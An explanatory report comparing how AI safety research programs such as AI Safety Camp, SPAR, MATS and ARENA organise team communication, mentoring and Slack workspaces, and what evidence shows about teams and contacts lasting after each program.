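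Arb considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure and estimated, with 70% confidence, that a similar camp would turn 5% to 10% of its participants into new researchers. A camp for 100 people costs $60,000 to $300,000, depending mainly on stipends and staff. Arb's middle estimates were therefore $12,000 and $30,000 per new researcher, compared with $53,000 for a typical one-year grant to someone learning to do AI safety research.

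Leech, the Arb director, was one of only four respondents who called the camp pivotal. Without Leech, the share falls from 17% to 13%.

The survey is the only useful source on lasting contact. The median respondent had interacted with five people from the camp afterwards, and several reported 10 to 15. The median number of people respondents would have felt comfortable contacting was also five. Two respondents had started new AI safety collaborations, unrelated to their camp projects, with people they had met through the camp.

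A median of five is fairly encouraging. The first eight editions had 251 participants in 74 teams by the organizers' count, or between three and four people per team. Someone who only kept up with their own team would normally have had two or three contacts, so the median respondent had probably also stayed in touch with a few people from other teams. However, Arb didn't say what counted as an interaction, so it could be anything from a single email to two years of working together.

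With only 24 replies, the median of five could also be far too high. Arb warned that people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to answer surveys. If none of the other 225 had contacted anyone, the median for all participants would be zero, and the two new collaborations would involve less than 1% of them. The true figures are probably somewhere in between, but the survey doesn't show where.

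A commenter on the assessment objected that the camps' format, leadership and participants had all changed too much for the camps to be evaluated as one program. Holton agreed that this was a concern, particularly because the early camps were in person and attracted people who were already unusually interested in the field. Holton therefore trusted the publication data more. But the figures on contact come from the survey, which covered the other camps too, and many of the friendships may well be among people who had lived in the same building for a week or more.

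Even the three virtual editions differed from one another. The fourth moved online in a hurry, and the sixth was the first virtual camp in which teams worked on problems chosen by mentors. None of the three used the current system, where leads recruit their own teams, so a participant in 2026 may have had a different experience.

In the same survey, 17 of the 24 respondents worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. Of the 20 who answered a question about later applications, 14 had mentioned their camp project in them, and two of those 14 thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job. These results give little evidence about whether the teams stayed together.

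### Teams that carried on

After the eighth edition, the organizers wrote in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* that most of the 14 teams were continuing their work. They had used the same sentence about six teams in an earlier post with the same title. It may have been true both times, but the reuse makes it weak evidence about either camp.

Grants are a stricter test of whether a team continued, because someone must still be interested enough to apply and a funder must find the plan convincing. In its appeal for the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp listed about $1.4 million that projects had received after starting at the camp. Nine of the 74 teams from the first eight editions (12%) are on the list. More teams probably continued, since the organizers learned of one missing grant only when an alumnus wrote to them, and a team can continue without funding.

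More than 40% of the money went to an eighth-edition project in which Koen Holtman led a team working on policy proposals for regulating high-risk AI. The team later launched AI Standards Lab, an organization that helps write technical standards for AI. The project received $10,000 from one funder, and then $184,000, $200,000 and $200,000 from three others. A member of the original team thought the organization would not exist without the camp.

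Ariel Gil, who works at AI Standards Lab, called the camp a good place to start such a project with volunteers, because funding is easier to get once there are initial results. Gil also guessed that finding a full-time job in the field would have taken at least a year longer without the camp. AI Standards Lab is the clearest case of a camp team becoming permanent, and the money must have helped, since few people can keep working ten hours a week for free indefinitely.

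The sixth edition's Modularity team studied how neural networks divide into parts that do separate jobs. It received $125,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a third author published an Alignment Forum post about modularity in biology. Bushnaq later became a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a sixth-edition alumnus at Apollo wrote that their camp project was "basically still continuing" there two years later. This was probably the Modularity project. They also thought that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended one of the camps. The research had thus continued in a new organization, with colleagues from several editions. This looks like one of the camp's better results, though by the strict definition the original team may well have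 ended.

A smaller project from the ninth edition also continued after the camp ended in April 2024. Marcel Mir had just finished a law degree when the team began working on a way for AI companies to disclose which copyrighted data they had used. That summer, the team submitted its proposal to a consultation by the European Union's AI Office. Mir wrote several months later that the team was still in contact with people in the working groups for the EU's code of practice. By then Mir was about to move to Brussels for a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group.

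There are far fewer accounts of teams that stopped. A team that never meets again after its final presentation has no particular reason to announce it. A few of the ninth edition's projects were canceled before the final presentations, but the organizers didn't publish the reasons. *AI Safety Camp 10* lists a plan for video advertisements that could go ahead only if somebody volunteered to lead it. One participant in the eighth edition told the organizers that they regretted joining because they could have learned more by doing something else.

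The organizers advise new teams not to commit to anything beyond the official end date, but encourage them to continue if they work well together. This seems sensible for people who have never met. Someone with a full-time job can promise 14 weeks much more easily than a year, and by April the members know whether they like working together and whether the idea is any good. AI Standards Lab is one team that began with a short commitment and continued long term.

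Under this advice, nobody agrees in advance to arrange the next meeting or look after the team's documents once the last presentation is over. This is a particular problem for projects that only make sense if they continue. *AI Safety Camp 11* describes a team that set out to create a YouTube channel about AI risk that could eventually sustain itself, with a first target of 1,000 subscribers. Its members didn't have to commit any time after the program ended.

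## SPAR: mentors choose how their teams talk

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, also puts people into small remote teams for about three months. A more experienced researcher proposes and supervises each project, whereas participants lead the projects at AI Safety Camp. Mentors spend 2 to 10 hours a week on SPAR. Their mentees range from undergraduates to mid-career professionals and spend 5 to 20 hours, and many have never done research before, according to SPAR.

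Student groups at Stanford, Berkeley and Georgia Tech started SPAR. By the time SPAR (2024) advertised its summer round, a small team outside the universities had taken over. That October, Covarrubias and Topaz (2024) announced in *Introducing Kairos* that their new nonprofit, Kairos, would run it.

SPAR has grown quickly since then. It offered 46 projects in spring 2025. For that fall, SPAR (2025) advertised more than 80 projects and expected over 200 mentees, and Kairos later reported that there were 309, in 55 countries. In spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, including its first in biosecurity, and took over 400 mentees. For fall 2026, Kairos (2026) reported 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

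Mentors choose their own mentees. In fall 2025, the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends trying for several projects, since 33% of people who applied to between six and ten got a place, compared with 13% of those who applied to one or two.

### A shared Slack and a separate app for each team

In early 2025, SPAR asked mentors to choose an accessible platform and communicate regularly with their mentees on it, suggesting Slack, Discord, Signal or WhatsApp. The program also had its own Slack workspace, so a mentee could read announcements there and have all their research discussions on Signal.

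SPAR asked the hundreds of people in its workspace to be kind, think about what they posted, and avoid irrelevant messages, advertisements and too much self-promotion. The rules didn't require teams to post about their work.

SPAR has since launched a new website and may have changed its advice about apps, but its staff still used Slack in mid-2026. The duties in Kairos' job advertisement, *SPAR Research Manager*, included "ongoing Slack and email support" for mentors and answering mentees' questions in both places.

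Mentors in 2025 were also supposed to hold a weekly team meeting, meet each mentee individually every week or two, and set up some way of tracking tasks. The previous year, SPAR's *Information on being a mentor* required only an hour a week and allowed mentors to let students manage the project among themselves. Under the 2025 expectations, a mentor with four mentees who holds a one-hour team meeting each week and sees each mentee for half an hour every two weeks spends an average of two hours a week in meetings, not counting time spent on messages.

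Some teams are much bigger. SPAR (2025) listed 43 teams for its spring Demo Day, an online event where teams present their work. The median team had three mentees, but the largest had 24 mentees and two mentors. A half-hour call with each mentee every two weeks would have taken those two mentors a combined six hours a week.

Twelve mentees were on more than one team. One was on three teams, each with a different mentor, and could have had to check three chat apps as well as SPAR's Slack.

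### A week in an invented team

Suppose a mentor in London supervises mentees in Mexico City, Lagos, Prague and Seoul. The team is testing whether one AI model can spot mistakes that another has deliberately put into code. The mentor chose Discord because three of the mentees already use it. The team tracks who is doing what, and by when, in a shared spreadsheet.

They meet on a Tuesday in early March at 2 p.m. London time, which is 8 a.m. in Mexico City and 11 p.m. in Seoul. They spend most of the hour arguing about whether the planted mistakes are too easy to find, and decide to write harder ones. This could have taken days in chat because of the time differences.

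Before hanging up, they add four tasks to the spreadsheet. The mentee in Lagos will write 50 harder examples by Thursday. By Sunday the mentee in Prague will run the detecting model on them, the mentee in Mexico City will write a script to score the results, and the mentee in Seoul will summarize three related papers.

On Wednesday the mentee in Mexico City posts an error message on Discord, and the one in Lagos replies with a fix 20 minutes later. Nobody will need this exchange again, so it can stay in the chat. On Thursday the new examples are ready, and the mentor writes on Discord that the team should use only one programming language from now on. Someone copies the decision into the spreadsheet, because the team will need to explain the change in its final report in May and won't want to search through two months of messages to find it.

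By Friday evening the mentee in Prague hasn't posted anything, which isn't worrying in a part-time program where many people work mostly at weekends. But late on Sunday the spreadsheet still lists the task as not started, and the mentee in Mexico City has asked for a few results to test the script on and had no reply.

The mentor sees both on Monday morning and privately messages the mentee in Prague to suggest moving their individual call from the following week to that day. The model turns out to be too big for the mentee's computer. The mentee had spent eight hours trying to make it fit and hadn't wanted to admit this in front of the others. They agree to start with a smaller model and apply for a research grant to rent a more powerful machine. SPAR offers grants of up to $30,000 per project for expenses like this.

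The mentor could not have learned much from the chat alone, since someone who is stuck can be just as quiet as someone who is busy. Having a task with a name and a date next to it helped. If the mentor had been traveling, the team would probably have found out at Tuesday's meeting. If the mentee had also skipped the meeting, SPAR's staff might not have heard about the problem until they collected midterm feedback several weeks later.

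### What the choice of app costs

Letting mentors choose has advantages. People reply faster in an app they already open every day, and a researcher who supervises a team for three hours a week may not want another workspace to check. A Signal or WhatsApp group can also continue after the program without anyone at Kairos having to keep it open or pay for it.

A team that sets up its own free Slack workspace is worse off, because the 90-day limit starts hiding its first messages just as the three months end and the team is deciding whether to continue.

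The main disadvantage is that SPAR's staff can't see most of the conversation. They rely on other sources, especially the regular written reports mentees must submit. They can also see who presents at the final Demo Day. The spring 2025 Demo Day list had 43 teams, only three fewer than the number of projects SPAR had advertised for that round, so nearly all the projects seem to have got that far. But a report from a team of five can look fine even when one member has stopped contributing.

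Short individual calls between staff and mentees would help with this, and they are part of the research manager's job. Until recently, Kairos had few people to make them. In January 2026, just before a round with more than 130 projects began, it had three staff, who also had other programs to run. Kairos acknowledged in a later job advertisement, *Head of SPAR*, that SPAR had "outgrown the bandwidth currently available to it."

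Kairos has since grown to 12 people and raised $50 million for the next two years. It plans to improve how it follows up with mentees and to hire dedicated research managers, a role MATS already has, to support newer or less experienced mentors. This seems like the right priority, because a new mentor may not notice in time that a mentee is stuck, whichever app the team uses.

Teams that use separate apps also can't see each other's discussions. About 58 of the spring 2026 projects were on alignment, evaluations and control (ways of keeping an AI system safe even if it is trying to cause harm). Some of those teams were probably working on the same problems, but a mentee would only find out if somebody mentioned it in SPAR's Slack, at an event or in a private conversation.

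People who join a project later have a similar difficulty. SPAR suggested that teams continuing their work could recruit new members through the program. Depending on the app, a recruit might not be able to read the group's earlier messages, so they would need to rely on the task tracker, the reports and explanations from teammates.

A team that does its daily work on WhatsApp probably uses the shared Slack workspace less, mainly for announcements or help from staff. SPAR also starts new cohorts much less often than BlueDot. In January 2026, Kairos expected to run no round between spring and fall, so a quiet SPAR Slack in July would be fairly normal.

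### How many teams continue

In early 2025, SPAR told prospective mentees that it was "common" for teams to continue their research together outside the program. This is plausible, since three months of part-time work is often too short to finish a paper, but SPAR didn't say how many teams had continued, how many it had asked, or how long they had continued.

SPAR's more recent claims are mostly about mentors. On its spring 2026 website, SPAR told prospective mentors that many mentor-mentee pairs kept working together, and that many mentors invited mentees back for another project or hired them. In its announcement of that round, SPAR listed lasting collaborations with mentors among past participants' achievements.

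A continuing pair is a much weaker result than a continuing team. If the mentor on each of the 80 projects in fall 2025 had kept working with only one mentee, SPAR could truthfully have said that every project led to a lasting collaboration, even though 229 of the 309 mentees (74%) had stopped.

According to SPAR's website, most projects lead to published papers or preprints (papers posted online before peer review). But a copy of Kairos's home page from around the fall 2025 round lists "50+" publications and "800+" people supported. At roughly four mentees per project, 800 people would be about 200 projects, so only about a quarter would have led to a publication. Excluding the 309 people in the fall round, who had hardly had time to publish, raises the share to about 40%. "Most" could still be right, because Kairos may have missed some papers and others may have come out later.

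Even an accurate count of papers wouldn't show how many teams continued. SPAR reported that some spring 2025 projects had won hackathons and been accepted at conferences before the round ended, so those successes came from work done during the program. A mentor can also finish a paper alone and list the mentees as co-authors for their earlier work.

A paper's publication date can be better evidence of whether a team kept working after its round ended. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) came out of a fall 2025 project and appeared in May, about five months after the round ended on 20 December. Its acknowledgments credit SPAR with funding and recruiting help, and state that the project wouldn't have existed without the program. At least some of the team probably kept working on it into 2026, if only to revise the text. This is only one example, and the publication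 date doesn't show how many of the original members were still involved.

The mentees quoted on SPAR's website don't settle the matter either. Noah, who was on a team of 17 mentees studying economic risks from AI, praised a mentor's guidance and hoped to work with them again. Greta received an offer for an AI safety job at Google during the program and started right as it ended. A new full-time job is one of the likelier reasons people leave a volunteer team.

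Kairos has better data on careers. Across all its programs, it found around 80 past participants in full-time roles at what it considers core AI safety organizations. An AI agent did the initial search, and staff checked each person by hand. Kairos calls the figure conservative and believes its programs were the main reason for a large fraction of these moves. However, the total includes people who never took part in SPAR, and it doesn't show whether anyone was still in touch with their old team.

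Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database that organizations can use to share information about program participants and job applicants who consent. Candidates can see everything in their profiles, add to it or opt out. Kairos also wants to use the database to track what programs achieve, and could use it to ask participants whether they still work with anyone from their team.

Kairos could start with the spring 2025 Demo Day list, which names the mentors and mentees on all 43 teams. It could search for later papers by the same groups of people, then write to the teams for which it found none. Some of those teams may have spent another year on an idea that didn't work, and a count based on publications would miss them.

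## MATS: Slack between mentor meetings and after the fellowship

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) pays people to do AI safety research full-time under an experienced mentor. Most of its fellows, whom it used to call scholars, share offices in Berkeley or London. At first, Slack supplements daily contact, because a fellow with a broken script can ask the person at the next desk instead of posting a message and waiting, as a SPAR mentee would have to. Slack probably matters more later, because most fellows continue with MATS for another 6 to 12 months, many of them somewhere else.

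### Ten or twelve weeks in the same building

MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for its 12-week summer 2026 program, its largest so far. The autumn program lasted ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, it was MATS's first autumn program, part of a move to three programs a year.

The number of MATS mentors has grown faster than the number of fellows. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reported 63 fellows and 20 mentors, and *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) reported 98 fellows and 57 mentors for summer 2025. The number of fellows per mentor fell from about three in early 2024 to about 1.7 in summer 2025 and 1.2 in summer 2026. Each fellow doesn't necessarily get more attention, since several mentors may supervise one project.

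Fellows normally work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours over a ten-week program, nearly three times what AI Safety Camp asks of its members. MATS provides housing and weekday lunches and dinners. In winter 2023–24, most fellows lived and worked at Lighthaven, a converted inn in Berkeley. One of them enjoyed having people around all the time but said it could sometimes be "a little bit much."

MATS lets some people take part remotely if their mentor is willing. Only five of the 63 fellows that winter were remote for the whole program.

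### An hour a week, and Slack in between

According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows should expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, "with more frequent communication via Slack." The wording has hardly changed since the 2022 announcement *SERI MATS Program*, published when a Stanford group helped run the program.

A reader of that announcement doubted that people could discuss anything substantive on Slack. Someone from Lightcone, the organization behind Lighthaven, replied that its productivity would drop by around 30% if it switched to email. They said emails were longer than necessary and colleagues could take half a day or more to answer, instead of an hour. The reader wondered whether the longer emails might contain more complex thoughts.

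Mentors in 2026 seem to partly agree with both views. Each MATS stream (one or more mentors with a shared research agenda) describes how its mentors work, and the descriptions in MATS's *Autumn 2026* and on the summer program's page vary a good deal.

| Stream | Scheduled meetings | Between meetings |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecasting and governance | Weekly | Consistently available on Slack |
| Physical defenses against engineered pathogens | 30 to 60 minutes a week | Quick questions on Slack, usually answered the same working day; comments in Google Docs for project feedback |
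| Deceptive behavior in AI systems | One hour a week | Slack replies typically within a day; extra calls on request |
| AI for biosecurity | 30 minutes every Monday and Thursday | Slack or email, typically within a day; no help with debugging code |
| AI control (summer) | One hour a week | Daily updates on Slack welcome; replies typically within two days |
| Interpretability, with Arthur Conmy (summer) | One hour a week, in a group | Frequent unscheduled meetings |
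| Alignment Research Center | At least one hour a week, sometimes two or three | Fellows work in the center's offices |

The pathogen stream's division of labor seems sensible, because a question about which dataset to use needs a quick answer, while a critique of a ten-page plan is easier to follow next to the text it refers to.

The program has only 50 working days, so reply times matter. A fellow who gets stuck on Tuesday and gets an answer from the mentor on Thursday may lose two of those days, and one who waits for the next meeting could lose five. Fellows who work near others in an office can often get help sooner, and some project teams in the stream run by Anthropic researchers meet briefly every day without their mentors.

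Fellows in winter 2023–24 generally got more than the minimum. They estimated that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and an average of three. These figures don't separate calls from messages. Fellows rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% considered mentorship the most valuable part of MATS.

Fellows gave more detail about Slack in the comments explaining their ratings. One fellow who put mentorship first had a mentor who read their updates daily, answered questions and sent new ideas several times a week. By contrast, in the last two or three weeks, a remote fellow met their mentor once a week for 20 to 30 minutes, mostly to report on progress, and got "almost no help" with the project on Slack. That mentor did offer emotional support and introduce the fellow to other people, who helped.

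Both mentors could presumably have used Slack in the same way. A promise of "more frequent communication" therefore means little to applicants until they know who their mentor is, especially if they will be working alone at home.

### What the research manager hears

Fellows also meet one to one with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps them get past obstacles. MATS used to offer optional coaching sessions on planning and productivity, but the coaches didn't usually talk to mentors. Two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, so nobody noticed if they had the same problem.

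In autumn 2023, a staff member in London and the mentor Ethan Perez tried a more systematic approach. The staff member met each of Perez's fellows every week and asked about their progress, obstacles, computing needs, and any feedback for Perez. Perez then received a written summary. According to Rocket and colleagues, Perez thought the notes provided almost all the value of a personal check-in with each fellow and wished they had started sooner.

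MATS adopted the system for its winter program. Of the 56 fellows who completed the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once. In 2026, research managers still meet weekly with most fellows and mentors. They may also comment on papers or join a research team in a supporting role, according to MATS's *Research Manager*.

*What I like about MATS and Research Management*, a post by a member of the London staff, says that mentors and fellows talk only about research, while research managers work with fellows on everything else, such as conflicts with colleagues, job applications and sleep. The post gives the default mentor meeting as 30 minutes a week, half the hour that MATS tells applicants to expect. Some of the autumn streams also list 30 minutes, so applicants probably shouldn't treat the hour as guaranteed.

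The division isn't always so clear. In *About my Job*, another London research manager describes weekly meetings of about 30 minutes in which fellows talked through results and planned experiments, and also discussed their well-being. Follow-up work, including commenting on drafts and sorting out expenses, took roughly another hour per fellow, though the time varied. The manager helped fellows decide what to ask their mentors and could send mentors a summary of the meeting with anything sensitive removed.

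Leaving out sensitive details matters because mentors help decide who gets an extension. A fellow who has wasted a week may not want to tell the person who will soon judge their work. If everybody meets a research manager by default, a fellow can also raise a problem without first asking for help.

One mentor said the research manager's meetings brought up small doubts and dissatisfactions that they would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all. Another switched from group meetings to individual ones after fellows passed on feedback through their research manager. Few fellows would probably post such a request in a Slack channel their mentor reads. The mentor is usually still the better person to ask about technical questions, and 40% of the mentors with a research manager thought research managers could use more research experience.

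Fellows were fairly enthusiastic about research management, rating their likelihood of recommending it to future fellows at 7.9 out of 10 on average. The median fellow thought it had helped them get 10% more done. The median fellow would have accepted a $1,000 grant in place of the meetings, and the median mentor would have accepted $3,000. These estimates are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. One experienced researcher thought the meetings were mostly a poor use of time, and about 7% of fellows believed their mentor could have done the job better and would have been willing to.

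Even so, the system lets MATS find out that a fellow is struggling without reading any messages. SPAR, with far fewer staff per participant, has had to rely more on written reports.

### The extension, when people spread out

After the main program, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. They can work in Berkeley, London or Washington, or remotely if their mentor agrees. Mentorship continues, and MATS arranges a stipend, housing and computing resources. For the autumn 2026 cohort, the stipend was $7,680 a month. A fellow who does a ten-week program and a six-month extension spends more than 70% of the fellowship in the extension.

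MATS gives slightly different figures for how many fellows continue. Its website says it accepts about 80% of fellows who apply for an extension, while *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* says over 80% of all fellows get one. Both could be roughly right only if nearly every fellow applies. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says about 75% continue.

It used to be harder for fellows to continue. After the winter 2023–24 program, 50 of the 63 fellows applied to continue and MATS accepted 36, or 57% of the cohort. Those accepted generally had to get their own funding from a grantmaker such as the Long-Term Future Fund. MATS now pays fellows to continue, which is at least part of the reason more of them do, so the increase isn't good evidence that fellows have grown closer to their mentors or each other.

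Those 36 fellows were in the extension from 1 April to 25 July 2024, and MATS has published a fairly detailed account of it. MATS had expected 20 of them to work at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office, but only about 16 did. Four worked in Berkeley and the other 16 worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons. Of the fellows who signed up for the London office, 58% came regularly, 25% came less often, and 17% hardly came at all.

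Sixteen fellows answered a survey near the end, and 18 answered a survey or gave an interview about five months afterwards. Most of the first group had worked in the London office. Remote fellows may well have been lonelier, but few of them answered the first survey.

Everybody appreciated having more time and freedom for research, but some felt more isolated than before or missed the energy of working alongside the whole cohort. MATS didn't publish how many felt this way or where they were working. Mentors were also less involved than in the main program, which MATS thought was a large part of why fellows found research managers more helpful during the extension.

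Although the extension hurt collaboration in some ways, one fellow, Sara Price, thought it might be the most valuable part of MATS because its looser structure allowed more collaboration with people in other streams. In the main program, fellows naturally collaborate with people who have the same mentor. The extension gives those with enough confidence a chance to find collaborators outside that group.

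Less confident fellows may need more help. The alumni advised their successors to find collaborators early, use the MATS Slack and approach people in the office even if it felt awkward. They also warned against withdrawing from everyone else to get more work done. Several suggestions, such as optional group discussions and more ways to exchange research with the rest of the cohort, were specifically about remote fellows. These fellows already had Slack, so access to a workspace evidently wasn't enough, and someone had to organize conversations in which they would be expected to speak.

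Five months later, some alumni had collaborators, funding and a clear research direction, while others lacked at least one of these and felt stuck. Three of the 18 who replied had no job. MATS thought it could do more to match people with collaborators. It was also considering peer support groups, because its staff had limited time for a growing number of alumni.

About 75% of the extension fellows had released finished research, such as a paper, a blog post or code, but this figure doesn't show whether they stayed in touch.

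### Whom alumni still know

The best figures on relationships come from a survey that MATS ran in early to mid-2024 of alumni from its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of those alumni, 72 replied, a response rate of 46%, compared with 10% for Arb's survey of AI Safety Camp.

Of the 72 alumni who answered the survey, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS, 54% had met a mentor or adviser, and 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about. Even on the very pessimistic assumption that nobody who didn't answer had met a collaborator, about 45 people, or 29% of all alumni, had met one.

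Some respondents described lasting contact, which is a stronger result than just meeting a collaborator. One had been discussing research with their mentor for almost two years, and another said that researchers they had met through MATS now asked them for comments on drafts. MATS selected these responses for publication and didn't report how many alumni could have said something similar.

When asked what would help at their current career stage, 46% of alumni chose connections to research collaborators and 39% chose job recommendations. The median fellow from summer 2023 had met six potential collaborators during the program, but some of those people had probably taken jobs or moved on to other topics by the time a new project came up.

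Fellows in winter 2023–24 answered questions about their contacts at the start and end of the program. The median fellow gained five professionals they felt able to ask for advice and five people they could imagine working with. Remote fellows gained fewer. Rocket and colleagues took this as a sign that networking events had helped, but shared meals and housing could explain it just as well. Only five fellows were fully remote, so a few unusual people could also have caused the difference.

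The newer figures from MATS are mainly about careers and do not update the 63%. In September 2026, MATS's *Community Manager (Berkeley)* (2026) said that the organization had trained over 630 researchers since 2021, that 75% of fellows from before 2026 still worked in AI alignment, and that about 10% had co-founded organizations.

### The alumni Slack

Alumni can use the MATS Slack after they leave. In the follow-up to the spring 2024 extension, many said it was helpful for finding jobs and collaborators and for discussing current safety research. This is better evidence than a program's promise to applicants, because it comes from people who had finished several months earlier. But at most 18 people took part, and "many" could mean anything from a handful to nearly all of them.

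MATS doesn't appear to have published how many alumni belong to the Slack workspace, how often they post, or whether they have their own channels. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* promises "an active global alumni network" but doesn't explain how its members communicate. The community manager's job description includes helping fellows leave the program and organizing social events, but doesn't mention alumni or Slack.

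Fellows can miss useful contacts when they are left to find each other. One group of new fellows set out to extend a previous fellow's research without knowing or being introduced to that person. MATS thought an early conversation could have saved them several weeks. A research manager who had worked with both could have suggested one, but MATS acknowledged that this is much harder when different managers oversee the projects. Newcomers can find earlier work by searching Slack only if someone has discussed it in a channel they can see and they think to look.

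Slack also doesn't account for most of the friendships and collaborations that last. Fellows spend at least ten weeks in the same offices, eat together and often live together. Most then get at least six more months of funding to continue their research. Fellows who still message each other on Slack a year later would probably have kept in touch some other way if MATS had closed the workspace.

Alumni who recommend the program on MATS's website mention mentors, colleagues and the working environment, and one of them later got funding for a project with a collaborator they had met there. Marius Hobbhahn, who attended in winter 2022–23 and now runs Apollo Research, believes Apollo would almost certainly not exist without MATS. Founders need to know and trust each other, and at MATS they could follow one another's research and find out whom they liked working with before committing to anything.

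## ARENA's study workspace and an accountability group that went quiet

People who are teaching themselves AI safety at home may not know anyone else interested in it, whereas MATS fellows work alongside colleagues. Callum McDougall, who co-wrote the Modularity team's post at AI Safety Camp, has tried to help people studying at home twice. In 2022 McDougall started the AI Safety Accountability Programme (ASAP), a Slack workspace for members to report their progress to each other. McDougall also founded the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a bootcamp in London that has a separate Slack workspace for people doing its exercises elsewhere.

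### Recreating a summer in Berkeley

McDougall had spent part of that summer at MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp that the AI safety organization Redwood Research ran in Berkeley. McDougall found it very motivating to be surrounded by people who cared about AI safety, and thought even a much weaker version of that would be worth having online. At least five other participants said they would like to join. On 10 September, *Join ASAP (AI Safety Accountability Programme)* (McDougall, 2022) opened the group to anyone who might want to work in AI safety but wasn't doing so yet. McDougall chose the name only for the post's title.

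Members would post a short update about every two weeks, perhaps on a book they had read, a project they were building or a job they had applied for. Weekly calls would be optional. If more than about six people joined, McDougall expected to divide them into smaller groups for personal check-ins, since people tend to feel less accountable in large groups.

Members could also add themselves to a directory, saying what they were learning and what kind of accountability they wanted. A second table listed the check-in groups. Newcomers could pick one that suited them, but the AI Safety Accountability Programme's *Getting started* asked them to check with the group's members first, in case the group wanted to stay small.

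Other AI safety workspaces already existed, and the AI Alignment Slack had a channel for finding study partners, but McDougall thought a small workspace devoted entirely to accountability would work better than one channel in a large workspace. Many of the other groups also had a narrow focus. The Alignment Studies Slack, for example, mainly followed a course list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but McDougall imagined most people would want more flexibility because they would all be doing slightly different things.

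One commenter on *Join ASAP (AI Safety Accountability Programme)* thought people needed early feedback more than accountability. Someone who has promised to finish a project may keep going in a completely wrong direction when an outsider could have spotted the mistake at once. ASAP's updates might have prompted such feedback, but only if another member knew enough about the topic to give it.

Another commenter wanted the group to use Discord because of Slack's 90-day limit on free workspaces. McDougall preferred Slack's reply threads and formatting and was willing to pay for it, which would have cost $175 a month for 20 people. McDougall became more open to Discord after learning that it had added threads, but members voted 14 to 6 for Slack. If all 20 voters had posted on schedule, the main channel would have had about ten updates a week.

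Joining was sometimes difficult. Commenters reported at least five times that the invitation link had stopped working, and McDougall kept having to replace it.

### Why ASAP went quiet

McDougall later added a note to the top of the post, calling the group a mostly unsuccessful experiment that was "no longer very active." The note gives two main reasons. Members had no single shared focus, whereas ARENA's Slack had the course material and the Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack had the TransformerLens software library. McDougall also thought the workspace and its features had been designed from the top down instead of growing out of what members wanted.

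The first reason is convincing. When someone is stuck on an exercise in a shared course, anyone who has finished it can help, and the answer may be useful to the next person who gets stuck. But the others can't say much beyond "well done" to someone who reports reading two chapters of a textbook. The flexibility McDougall had advertised as an advantage therefore turned out to be a problem, because members doing unrelated things had little reason to read each other's updates.

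The second reason is weaker. McDougall decided on the updates, calls and check-in groups before most members arrived, but also invited suggestions and let members vote on the app. BlueDot's staff decide far more about their workspace, including who is in which group, yet *In-person AI safety communities* rates it as very active. A volunteer group may be different, since nobody has to follow a routine they didn't choose.

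ASAP had no staff, and McDougall's note doesn't mention any. Somebody had to renew the links, welcome newcomers and write to people who had stopped posting, but McDougall soon had much more to do elsewhere. ARENA's second bootcamp, which lasted six weeks, began on 22 May 2023, less than nine months after ASAP's launch.

Missing an update also had no consequences. At AI Safety Camp, Chris Leong finished work because a team meeting was coming up, but ASAP's calls were optional. McDougall had specifically recommended the group to people who couldn't commit time regularly, who probably needed a deadline most and were least likely to meet one.

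The group may also have lost some members because they found jobs in AI safety. People already working in the field were welcome, but McDougall expected them to benefit less, so members had less reason to stay once they were hired. A course replaces its graduates with a new cohort, but ASAP depended on people finding an old post whose link still worked.

It's hard to say which of these problems mattered most, because ASAP had all of them at once. If ARENA's workspace did better, a lack of deadlines can't be the whole explanation, since people studying ARENA's exercises alone don't have deadlines either. McDougall didn't say whether any of the check-in groups continued elsewhere.

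### Learning ARENA's material alone

ARENA teaches the engineering skills needed for technical AI safety research. It starts with an optional week on neural networks, followed by a week each on how language models work internally, reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) and testing what models can do. Participants spend the last week on their own project. On most days they work through coding exercises in pairs, according to ARENA. For example, they build and train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and write a multiple-choice test to run on existing models. ARENA scheduled its ninth bootcamp for 5 October to 6 November 2026.

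ARENA selected 31 people from about 280 applicants, or 11%, for its sixth bootcamp in autumn 2025. Everyone else can do the exercises free online.

It takes a lot longer, though. Participants in the sixth bootcamp estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 10.8 weeks on average, compared with an average estimate of 10.2 weeks a year earlier. If participants meant 40-hour weeks, someone with a job who studies ten hours a week would need about ten months, nearly three times as long as a SPAR project. ARENA selected these participants partly for their programming ability, so other people might well need longer. Many people would probably give up in that time without someone to study with or ask for help.

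### The open study workspace

The Slack workspace is meant to help with this. ARENA's resource page for independent learners describes channels for introductions, suggestions and particular chapters of the course, as well as a #study-groups channel where people can propose an online or in-person group and then create a channel for it. Learners can go at their own pace, and ARENA describes its approach as "bottom-up, not top-down," the same contrast McDougall drew when explaining ASAP's failure.

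In practice, the two designs were fairly similar. Both let people choose a small group, and in both the organizers had set up the main structure in advance. ARENA went further for the full-time online participants in its third bootcamp, giving them nine channels, including ones for asking questions about the material, reporting mistakes in it and requesting help from a teaching assistant. They also had a directory, as ASAP's members did. The more important difference seems to be that ARENA's exercises regularly gave people something to post.

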